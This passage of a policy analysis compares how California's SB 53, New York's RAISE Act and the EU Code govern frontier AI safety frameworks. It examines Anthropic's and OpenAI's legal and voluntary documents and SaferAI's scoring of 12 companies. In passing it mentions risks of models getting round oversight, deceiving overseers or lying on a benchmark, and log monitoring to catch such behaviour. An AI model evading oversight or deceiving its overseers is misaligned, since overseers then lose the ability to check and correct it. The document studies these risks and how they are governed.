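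A company would answer that legislators dropped "in specific detail" from an earlier version of the bill, as the CalMatters digests show. Courts often treat such a deletion as deliberate. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the law was weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

The act prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company therefore cannot invent a testing programme, but it can give a truthful description with little detail.

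### The ten topics

A framework that omits any of these topics breaks the law, however good the rest of it is. The numbers follow the statute.

1. **Standards.** The developer describes how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act names none of them, so a company may pick the ones that suit it. Best practice in this field also comes largely from the few companies the act covers, which can cite one another's habits as the benchmark.
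2. **Capability thresholds.** The developer describes how it defines the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, and how it assesses models against them. It may use several tiers. The act leaves open how many thresholds there should be, how high they should sit, which tests decide whether a model has crossed one, and whether each listed cause of catastrophe needs its own.
3. **Mitigations.** The developer describes how it applies safeguards "based on the results" of its threshold assessments. This at least ties safeguards to test results. But the safeguards need not bring the risk down to any particular level, and the company need not announce in advance which result will trigger which safeguard.
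4. **Review before release.** The developer describes how it reviews its assessments, and the adequacy of its mitigations, when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. "Adequacy" is the nearest the list comes to a safety standard. The company judges what is adequate, however, and the act does not oblige it to hold back a model whose safeguards it finds wanting. It also leaves "extensively" undefined.
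5. **Outside assessment.** The developer describes how it uses third parties to assess risks and test safeguards. It does not have to use any. There are no rules on how independent the assessors must be, how long they get or what they may see, so a contractor whom the company pays and instructs could qualify.
6. **Updating.** The developer describes how it revises the framework, including "any criteria that trigger updates", and how it decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report. The second part gives the company a hand in defining when a separate legal duty applies to it. A lenient answer could spare it from reporting on successive upgrades, although the Attorney General could dispute its reading.
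7. **Security of model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from outsiders and from its own staff. It need not identify the attackers the company expects to stop, and defences that defeat a lone criminal may fail against a foreign intelligence service.
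8. **Incident response.** The developer describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident in the statutory definition involve actual death, injury or other harm, so a framework that keeps to the legal term could leave out most near misses. No particular response is compulsory, not even withdrawing the model.
9. **Internal governance.** The developer describes the practices it has instituted "to ensure implementation of these processes". It need not name a responsible officer, involve its board or carry out an internal audit.
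10. **Internal use.** The developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. This is the only topic that mentions a specific way for a model to go wrong. How often the company must look for it, and by what method, is up to the company.

Thresholds, mitigations and release review are also the main parts of the early voluntary frameworks, and Anthropic's first policy connected them. SB 53 lists the parts but does not require a company to connect them.

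### What a company may black out

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a complete account of how a company's filters recognise questions about weapons would help people evade them. Protecting trade secrets is a much broader reason for redaction, because a company can plausibly claim that the details of its tests have commercial value. The Attorney General could contest whether a redaction is "necessary", but SB 53 does not give any official routine access to the hidden text, so the state would presumably have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit.

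In practice the redaction rules may matter less than the verb "approaches", because they apply only to what a company has put in the document. A company can keep a sensitive detail in an internal manual and publish a general description instead. It then has no redaction to justify and no duty under these rules to keep the missing detail. Readers can at least see from a redaction that something specific exists, but a company that writes down its real test and redacts two lines will look more secretive than one that publishes only a general paragraph.

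### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of S. 8828, requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the ten topics. Both changes of wording help the reader. "Handles" suggests something a company actually does, whereas a company can have an approach to a problem it has not yet dealt with. "In detail" gives New York's Attorney General grounds to object to a thin answer. The act does not define how much detail is enough, and it takes effect only in January 2027, so companies have had no enforcement to learn from. The new DFS office could presumably define the phrase in a rule. It may also consider requiring companies to publish more or to send it their frameworks.

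Law firms have paid little attention to the difference. Morrison Foerster tells clients in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two states "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks". Davis Polk writes as though California also required a detailed description, and advises companies to reuse their California compliance work. A developer that follows this advice will probably publish one document for both states and wait to see whether New York objects.

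The amendment that introduced this wording also removed several duties. In the version Hochul signed in December 2025, as printed by the New York State Senate, the ban on unreasonably risky deployments covered a model's release to customers and much of a company's own use of it. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place, make senior staff responsible for compliance, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

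The earlier version of the act gave the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division the right to read the safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Officials could have compared that copy with the published one to see what the company had redacted. The rewritten act has no such right of access, but it covers subjects that the old protocol could omit, such as outside assessment and industry standards.

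Legislators had already removed a yearly independent audit from the bill before the amendment. The audit appears in an earlier print kept by the New York State Senate, but not in the one Hochul signed. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, dates the earlier print to 3 June 2025 and the signed one to 9 June. The same revision deleted a clause requiring a protocol to state its requirements precisely enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. That clause would have dealt with vagueness directly, without putting a single threshold into law.

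### What the EU Code requires

A signatory's framework has to explain how the company will carry out each step of the Code's procedure.

The company first identifies risks. Besides the four that the Code names, it must look for others through a structured process. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then analyses the risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, estimating how likely and severe the harm would be, and monitoring the model after release.

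The company next decides whether the risk is acceptable, and here the Code is much more exact than SB 53. For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The framework must justify the tiers, outline the safeguards needed at each, and estimate when the company will build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must also allow a safety margin for error in its tests.

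The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company must also state which attackers its security is intended to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a government, and insiders. Finally, it must make particular parts of the organisation, from the board down, responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk, and give them the resources they need.

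Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything from the summary that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office also receives the full Model Report for each model, while the public gets a summary under the same conditions.

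| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten | Measurable tiers, safeguards, forecasts and responsibilities |
| Who must receive the unredacted text | No one | No one, though DFS may consider requiring companies to send in their frameworks | AI Office |
| What the public receives | The framework, with redactions | The framework, with redactions | A summary, where necessary for assessing or mitigating risk |
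| Grounds for removing material | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |

Officials at the EU's AI Office can therefore read details that the public cannot, whereas California's government holds no fuller version than the one companies publish. The European arrangement probably makes it easier for companies to be exact, because their lawyers have less reason to remove a precise threshold that only a regulator will see. Toxic-use plans in Massachusetts could similarly be frank because they were confidential. But customers, researchers and journalists have to trust the AI Office to read the full version critically.

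### Two answers to one duty

The duty on capability thresholds shows how far apart two lawful answers can be. Both of the following are inventions, written for illustration, and neither comes from a real company. The first is about as thin as SB 53 seems to allow:

> We define capability thresholds to help us identify frontier models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Our safety team sets these thresholds based on current research and evaluates models against them using methods it considers appropriate. We may use more than one tier of thresholds, and we refine them as the science develops.

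The second is substantive:

> To test whether a model reaches biology tier 2, we recruit 60 biology graduates who have never worked with dangerous pathogens. Half use the model and half use only a search engine. Both groups plan the same laboratory project, which outside specialists have chosen as a harmless stand-in for making a weapon. A model reaches tier 2 if its group gets at least twice as many steps right as the search-engine group. To allow for error, we treat any result of 1.7 times or more as reaching the tier. We run this study before releasing any model trained with more than four times the compute of the last one studied. We do not release a tier 2 model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to get prohibited help from it and have failed. Similar entries cover cyberattacks and loss of control.

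Both answers probably comply with SB 53, because both describe how the company defines its thresholds and assesses models against them. If the second company recruits only 20 graduates, or ends the outside testing after 50 hours, it has broken its own framework and the Attorney General can sue. It is hard to see how the first company could breach its paragraph, short of having no thresholds at all. In New York, the first company's answer would be at real risk of not complying, because it contains no detail.

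The Code's requirements are much harder to meet:

| Requirement in the EU Code | Thin answer | Substantive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers for each of the four named risks | No, it names no risk | Three of the four, with harmful manipulation missing |
| Tiers based on capabilities and measurable | No | Yes |
| At least one tier the model has not reached | Impossible to tell | Yes, until a model reaches tier 2, when the company needs a tier 3 |
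| Safeguards for each tier | No | Partly, since it omits protection of the weights |
| Safety margin | No | Yes, the 1.7 rule |
| Reasons for choosing the tier | No | No, it does not explain why the line is at twice as many steps |
| Estimate of when a future model will pass the next tier | No | No |

The thin answer meets none of these requirements. The substantive answer is as precise as a California official could want, but it would still need several additions.

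The same example shows how a signatory could use its freedom to write its own criteria to set a very high threshold. Suppose the graduates with a search engine get 10 per cent of the steps right, so a model reaches tier 2 when its group gets 20 per cent right. If the company had written "nine times" instead of "twice", the group would need 90 per cent. The tier would still be measurable and no model would have reached it, but its safeguards might never come into force. The only obstacles are the requirement to justify the figure and the AI Office's readiness to reject a bad justification.

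### Whether the law should set the content

The usual argument for letting companies decide what their frameworks contain is that the technology changes faster than legislation. A statute built around one test would be out of date as soon as every new model passed it, and a mistaken rule could be hard to repeal. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the policy analyst Dean Ball regards SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength, because policymakers cannot define the best standards for a field moving this quickly and technologists should lead the way. Ball advised the Carnegie group whose report came out in November 2026 and has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi.

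Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. She accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but objects that SB 53 leaves the job to the companies that will have to meet them. She contrasts this with accounting in the United States, where a private expert body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and nobody thinks a listed company should draft the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI. Government would define the outcomes it wants, and would license and supervise competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

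Gallagher also explains that independent audits would not be enough on their own, because an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will report that the company complied. Illinois may face this problem when its audits begin in 2028. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly argues that developers should not set safety standards alone, and makes this the first of its minimum conditions for a federal law. It claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them, and that "no external standard stood in the way".

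The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants record transactions that have already happened, and they have long experience of what to count. A body setting AI standards would have to estimate the likelihood of events that have never occurred, without an agreed method. It would also probably recruit many of its experts from the companies it was meant to constrain. Gallagher concedes that no such institution exists yet.

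Strict content requirements could also distort developers' tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that its firm thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing one could have forced the company to slow down while competitors carried on. He does not believe this led the company to make unreasonable calls. If a statute fixed the thresholds and developers still ran their own tests, every developer would feel some of that pressure. Gallagher's answer is that Anthropic's policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. A rule that bound every developer would reduce the disadvantage of pausing, since rivals with equally capable models would have to pause too. This seems right, but developers would still be tempted to read borderline results generously, so content rules would work much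 better with outside testing.

Ball's argument is weakest against rules about form. A law can require a company to set measurable thresholds and state the consequence of crossing each one, while letting the company choose the numbers. The EU Code does this, and New York's deleted clause on checkable requirements would have done part of it. Neither rule depends on a particular test, so neither goes out of date when the tests change. A company could still choose a precise threshold that is far too high, so someone would also need the power to reject it.

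SB 53 does not expressly authorise any California agency to write rules on how detailed frameworks must be, although the Carnegie report lists this among the choices the state still has to make in implementing the act. Cal OES may issue regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, and the Department of Technology may only recommend changes to definitions. More detailed frameworks would have to come from a successful lawsuit by the Attorney General, a new act of the legislature, or companies that chose to write them.

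## The separate documents companies write for the law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was already more detailed than SB 53 requires when the law took effect, but Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply and kept the older one as a voluntary policy. OpenAI did the same five months later. California's Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its frontier AI framework, but breaking a voluntary policy is not in itself a violation.

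### One document or two

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Until then, its only standing framework was the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. Gallagher accuses OpenAI of sidestepping the Preparedness Framework with a coding model it released in February 2026.

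For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with nine related documents that companies had published beside them. All nine related documents came from Anthropic or OpenAI. The table covers the seven companies most likely to fall under the state laws.

| Company | Standing safety policy | Separate document for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023; version 3.4 in July 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025; version 2 in July 2026 |
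| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, from December 2023; version 2 in April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024; version 3.1 in April 2026 | None in Zhu's collection |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025; renamed Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026 | None in Zhu's collection |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, from February 2025; renamed in December 2025 and revised in June 2026 | None in Zhu's collection |
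| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025; revised in February 2026 | None in Zhu's collection |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | None in Zhu's collection |

Microsoft has only one framework, which has the same title as OpenAI's legal document. Zhu looked for related documents mainly to see where deleted commitments had gone, so the search could have missed a compliance document that a company published in an obscure place.

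At least two of the single documents show the influence of the new laws. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced the title "Risk Management Framework" with one beginning "Frontier Artificial Intelligence", which is close to the statute's term. In February 2026, Microsoft changed its promised discussions of how its framework might need to improve from every six months to every twelve, saying it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a yearly assessment, so Microsoft reduced its promise to the legal minimum. Amazon's framework is older than SB 53, and Amazon may not have trained a model large enough to need one.

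### What OpenAI promises in each document

OpenAI declares in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53. The same document is also the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. A promise that appears only in the fuller framework therefore probably does not bind OpenAI under SB 53.

The document sorts models into three tiers each for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the middle weapons tier when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The top cyber tier covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI uses predetermined test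 scores as a sign that a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not publish the scores in the document, and it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". OpenAI sets no tiers there for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them, and calls most of its work on loss of control exploratory.

The safeguards are much vaguer, because no tier has any of its own. In a single general clause, OpenAI states that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them to the model and its deployment "as appropriate". It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". No state law requires a company to make this promise, but SB 53 obliges OpenAI to keep it once made. OpenAI never defines an acceptable level, so to prove a breach, the Attorney General would probably need evidence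 that the company itself had judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

The voluntary Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to ratings. When OpenAI rated its February coding model "High" for cybersecurity, it said it was "activating associated safeguards". Critics could then argue that the rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The legal document could not have led to this dispute, because reaching a tier there does not require any particular safeguard. However, Zhu notes that the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

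OpenAI writes in the legal document that a model within acceptable risk "may be approved", but does not say who approves it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and so do outside experts, "as available and appropriate". For further detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, so the legal document depends on the voluntary one for a topic that SB 53 requires it to cover. An Attorney General could argue that the appendix is part of the binding framework, especially because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", but no court has considered the question.

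OpenAI is clearer about who controls its legal document. Its legal department decides which revisions are necessary and oversees them. Material changes then go for oversight to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for EU compliance.

### What Anthropic promises in each document

The voluntary one of Anthropic's two documents, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is now in its third generation. It sets thresholds in four areas: known types of chemical and biological weapon, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The automated research threshold is the most exact. Anthropic will consider it crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider it crossed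 if AI progress runs at twice the previous pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Each threshold has a list of planned safeguards. For the threshold on help with known weapons, Anthropic writes that it will "maintain or improve on" existing protections, including filters at least as robust as its first-generation ones, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security controls. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development activity and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

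These are more specific than anything in OpenAI's legal document, but Anthropic hedges them too. It says specifics "may change", offers no guarantees against attackers who adapt, and describes the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and shares with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Independent outsiders also review the reports, according to Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments, but SB 53 does not require any of these steps.

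The Frontier Compliance Framework is the document that binds Anthropic in California. It divides models into risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for sabotage and loss of control, and for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covers a narrower range, with no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or manipulation. The two documents share at least one threshold, for automated research. Anthropic changed it in the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026 and updated the legal document to match sixteen days later.

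| | What triggers a safeguard | What the safeguard is | Who decides | Binding under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Ratings of High and Critical | Safeguards tied to the rating, adjustable if a rival releases without them | Procedure in an appendix | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers for each of three risks, plus "holistic judgment" | "Appropriate" mitigations; no deployment above an undefined acceptable risk | Approver unnamed; an internal group advises | Yes |
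| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Four thresholds, one with figures | Named protections for each threshold, with hedges | Anthropic, with reports to its board, its trustees and outside reviewers | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Tiers in four areas of risk | No binding mitigations, according to Gallagher | Anthropic; the law requires no outside approval | Yes |

### Is Anthropic's legal document thin?

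Gallagher sets out the Midas Project's criticism that the Frontier Compliance Framework is "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy and that Anthropic attaches no binding mitigations to its tiers. She thinks the company designed the document to be easy to pass.

Gallagher was writing before the current version of 24 July 2026. Nothing in Anthropic's log of revisions, which Zhu reproduces, suggests that the company has since addressed her criticism. In March it revised the tiers in all four areas and introduced "nascent" ones for harmful manipulation. In June it revised the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, and in July it revised the one for automated research again. All of these changes concern what counts as dangerous, and the log lists no new safeguard for a model that reaches a tier. The log is good but not conclusive evidence,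 since companies often leave things out when they describe their own revisions.

"No binding mitigations" is still slightly too strong. In the current text, Anthropic writes that its security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed", so it would break SB 53 if it stopped testing them or never had them independently reviewed. But almost any timetable could count as regular, and the sentence applies to every model whatever its tier. The document also covers a wider range of risks, so it is not thin in subject matter. Gallagher's criticism does hold in one respect, because the document does not tie a dangerous result to a required response, as Anthropic's original policy was mainly meant to do.

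### The reasons the companies give

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said the document was for complying with SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would state what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the rules. In the current policy, Anthropic gives two narrower reasons for keeping the documents separate. It wants the policy to focus on its most important measures and not "expand it to address every obligation we face". It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, whereas SB 53 defines the term by the number of deaths or the dollar amount of damage.

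OpenAI's reasons are similar. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the second document, which applies "relevant parts" of that approach to particular legal duties. It also noted that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the laws' compute thresholds. A capable model trained with less compute than either California's or the EU's threshold could therefore fall outside the legal document but still come under the voluntary one.

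Neither company mentions liability as a reason for writing a separate legal document, and the reasons they do give are sensible. A policy about existential threats is an awkward place to explain incident reporting procedures, and a company that must satisfy both California and the EU has good reason to write one document around their definitions. But these reasons don't explain why the legal document omits safeguards the company has already described elsewhere. Either company could have copied those safeguards into it or declared the relevant parts of its voluntary policy binding.

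### Shielding ambitious pledges or emptying the law

A generous explanation is that a separate policy lets a company set hard public goals, such as Anthropic's plan for its own testers to outperform outside hackers, without risking a lawsuit if it falls short. The law makes precise pledges riskier, so a company that had to put every promise into one enforceable document would be tempted to make them all vaguer.

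The case of xAI, which has only one document, gives this some support. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) recorded two numerical limits in xAI's framework. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons, and lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The limit on lying remained in the version xAI published just before SB 53 took effect. Zhu found that the version of 30 June 2026 replaced it with a statement that xAI applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, and gave no figure. If that framework was xAI's legal one, xAI removed a limit that could have exposed it to a fine after six months. However, xAI gave no explanation, and the new wording echoes the EU Code, so it may simply have been rewriting the document to fit the Code.

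The threshold was also a poor safeguard from the start. It allowed a great deal of lying, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that xAI's measures against loss of control did not correspond to the threshold.

Meta's experience suggests the opposite. When it revised its only framework in April 2026, it added 57 commitments by Zhu's count, many more than it weakened. But it also relaxed an important rule. The old framework barred Meta from releasing a model it rated high-risk, while the new one allows release once mitigations have reduced the risk.

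Anthropic's own record is the main problem for the generous explanation. If legal risk was the threat to its strictest pledges, keeping them out of the document it wrote for the law should have made them safer. But in February 2026, two months after separating the documents, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally. It cited competition, which separating the documents could not protect against, and argued that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

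Separating the documents also protects companies less than it seems to, because SB 53's ban on false statements covers more than the legal document. A company may abandon a voluntary promise, but if Anthropic claimed to run safeguards listed in its voluntary policy and did not, the Attorney General would have grounds to sue.

The less generous explanation is that separate documents leave the legal duty with little content. Legislators built SB 53 on the frameworks that large developers already had. If a company can keep its existing framework outside the law and write a weaker one to comply, its duty to follow its own framework covers only promises it chose knowing they could be enforced. OpenAI's documents fit this account well. Its tiers describe dangers in some detail but don't require any particular safeguard, and lawyers control the revisions.

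The legal documents contain some things the voluntary ones lacked. Anthropic has published tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation, and OpenAI has made an enforceable promise not to deploy a model whose risk it considers unacceptable. Before 2026, California could not enforce any framework. But these gains matter less to whether the law produces real safety work than the documents' failure to link dangers to responses. On present evidence, separating the legal documents from the voluntary ones has weakened the duty California imposes more than it has helped companies keep their voluntary commitments ambitious.

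### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct test is what companies add in later versions. If they add safeguards as they gain experience, the first versions were probably just cautious, but if they add only definitions, they are probably avoiding commitments they could break. Anthropic has recorded new tiers and thresholds in its three revisions, but no new safeguards. This is some evidence of avoidance, though Anthropic's account of the changes is hard to check because it has withdrawn the earlier versions. OpenAI has published only one version. It has promised to assess it at least once every twelve months and to publish a log of material changes within 30 days.

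Promises can also change as they move from one document to the other. In 2025 Anthropic's voluntary policy committed it to plan for independent security testing by "industry-renowned" experts and for audits that sampled its controls. These details disappeared from the policy in February 2026. Zhu treats the compliance framework's sentence about regular testing and independent review as what remains of them. The promise became enforceable but lost most of its content, as one would expect if lawyers had rewritten it. This is only one example, but a researcher could trace others in the same way.

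The AI Office can judge this better than any outsider because signatories must give it their full frameworks. If OpenAI's unredacted text attaches safeguards to each tier, the company has accepted the substance and is only keeping it from the public. If that text is as general as the summary, secrecy cannot be the reason the summary is so general.

From January 2027, New York's law will require companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies already contain much of this detail. The companies could move it into the documents that bind them, or file those documents as they are and wait for DFS to object.

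## How specific the frameworks are

Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies are more detailed than the documents they wrote to comply with the law, but neither policy makes clear what the company would do with a dangerous model. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risk, has measured how much such documents leave open. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

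### How the scoring works

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, what safeguards it plans, and who makes and checks its decisions. SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking.

A company gets 0 on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100 if it meets the highest possible standard, with marks of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 in between. Two researchers split the first round of marking, and two others checked every mark for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 marks, along with any relevant quotations.

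One criterion, for example, is whether a company has put its danger thresholds into numbers. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks both depend on whether a model gives an attacker "material uplift", meaning help beyond what public research or a search engine would provide. Amazon notes that researchers can measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. The raters gave Amazon some credit for choosing something measurable, but it never specifies how big the difference has to be, so they scored it 25 per cent and suggested adding figures.

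That mark makes up only about 2 per cent of Amazon's total, so if Amazon published a figure for every threshold and earned full marks, its overall score of 18 per cent would rise by less than two points. Yet the missing figure may matter most to someone who wants to know when Amazon would restrict a model. The totals indicate fairly well how complete a framework is, but they are a poor guide to any single promise.

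The table shows the seven companies most likely to fall under the state laws.

| Company | Governance | Safeguards | Judging risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
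| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A company that copied the best-scoring existing provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median (last row). Companies therefore can't easily claim that more specific promises are impossible, since a competitor has already made one on most subjects.

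The gap between the median and the best marks is widest in governance, at 55 points, and narrowest in judging risks, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices, such as risk committees and internal audits, from banks and airlines, whereas nobody may yet know how to calculate an acceptable level of risk from an AI model. If so, companies have much less excuse for weak governance sections than for vague thresholds.

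### Five kinds of vagueness

Many thresholds use terms that can't be measured. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds, often because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defined neither term. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but no company stated how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it became unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues wanted thresholds such as a chance below 1 per cent a year of causing more than $500 million in damage.

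OpenAI's threshold for models that speed up AI research is one of the few that include figures. A model crosses it by making an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. These figures give people a shared standard for judging whether OpenAI has reached that point, though they could still disagree about whether it has.

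Discretionary language such as "may" or "as appropriate" lets a company meet a commitment whatever it does. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", so leaving the system running would not break the commitment. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to seek outside advice on its tests "as deemed appropriate".

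The raters scored such wording lower than firm promises, which helps explain why they put Google DeepMind a point behind Meta. Meta's framework was more explicit, but that doesn't make Meta the more careful company. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers safety research and other conduct, gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

Several companies measure their own risk against what competitors do. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model no more dangerous than one already on the market would not reach it. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

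Each company's reasoning is sensible on its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if five developers all have such a clause and one of them releases a model with no protection against cyberattacks, the other four may do the same without breaking their frameworks. Predicting what any of them will do therefore requires predicting what the least careful one will do.

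Companies also promise to work out safeguards later. Anthropic wrote of developing plans to audit its security programme, and Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches" to the most advanced models that might deceive their overseers. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. Deferring these safeguards is partly honest, because nobody has a proven method for controlling a model that might deceive its overseers. But a promise to do research has no deadline, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is ready or on schedule.

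Finally, it is often unclear who can stop a release. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50 per cent for describing how the company decides whether to go ahead, but far fewer give anyone the independence to refuse. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero. OpenAI wrote that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", though its board of directors can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google DeepMind referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

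All five kinds of vagueness affect what the companies say about stopping. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50 per cent, on whether they would halt work if their safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at its highest threshold seems firmer than xAI's "may", but beyond that it is hard to say which company would stop sooner.

### Having a section on a topic

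METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the same 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It recorded which of nine elements each policy contained, without scoring them, and its results look much better. All 12 policies had safeguards for released models, 11 covered the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds.

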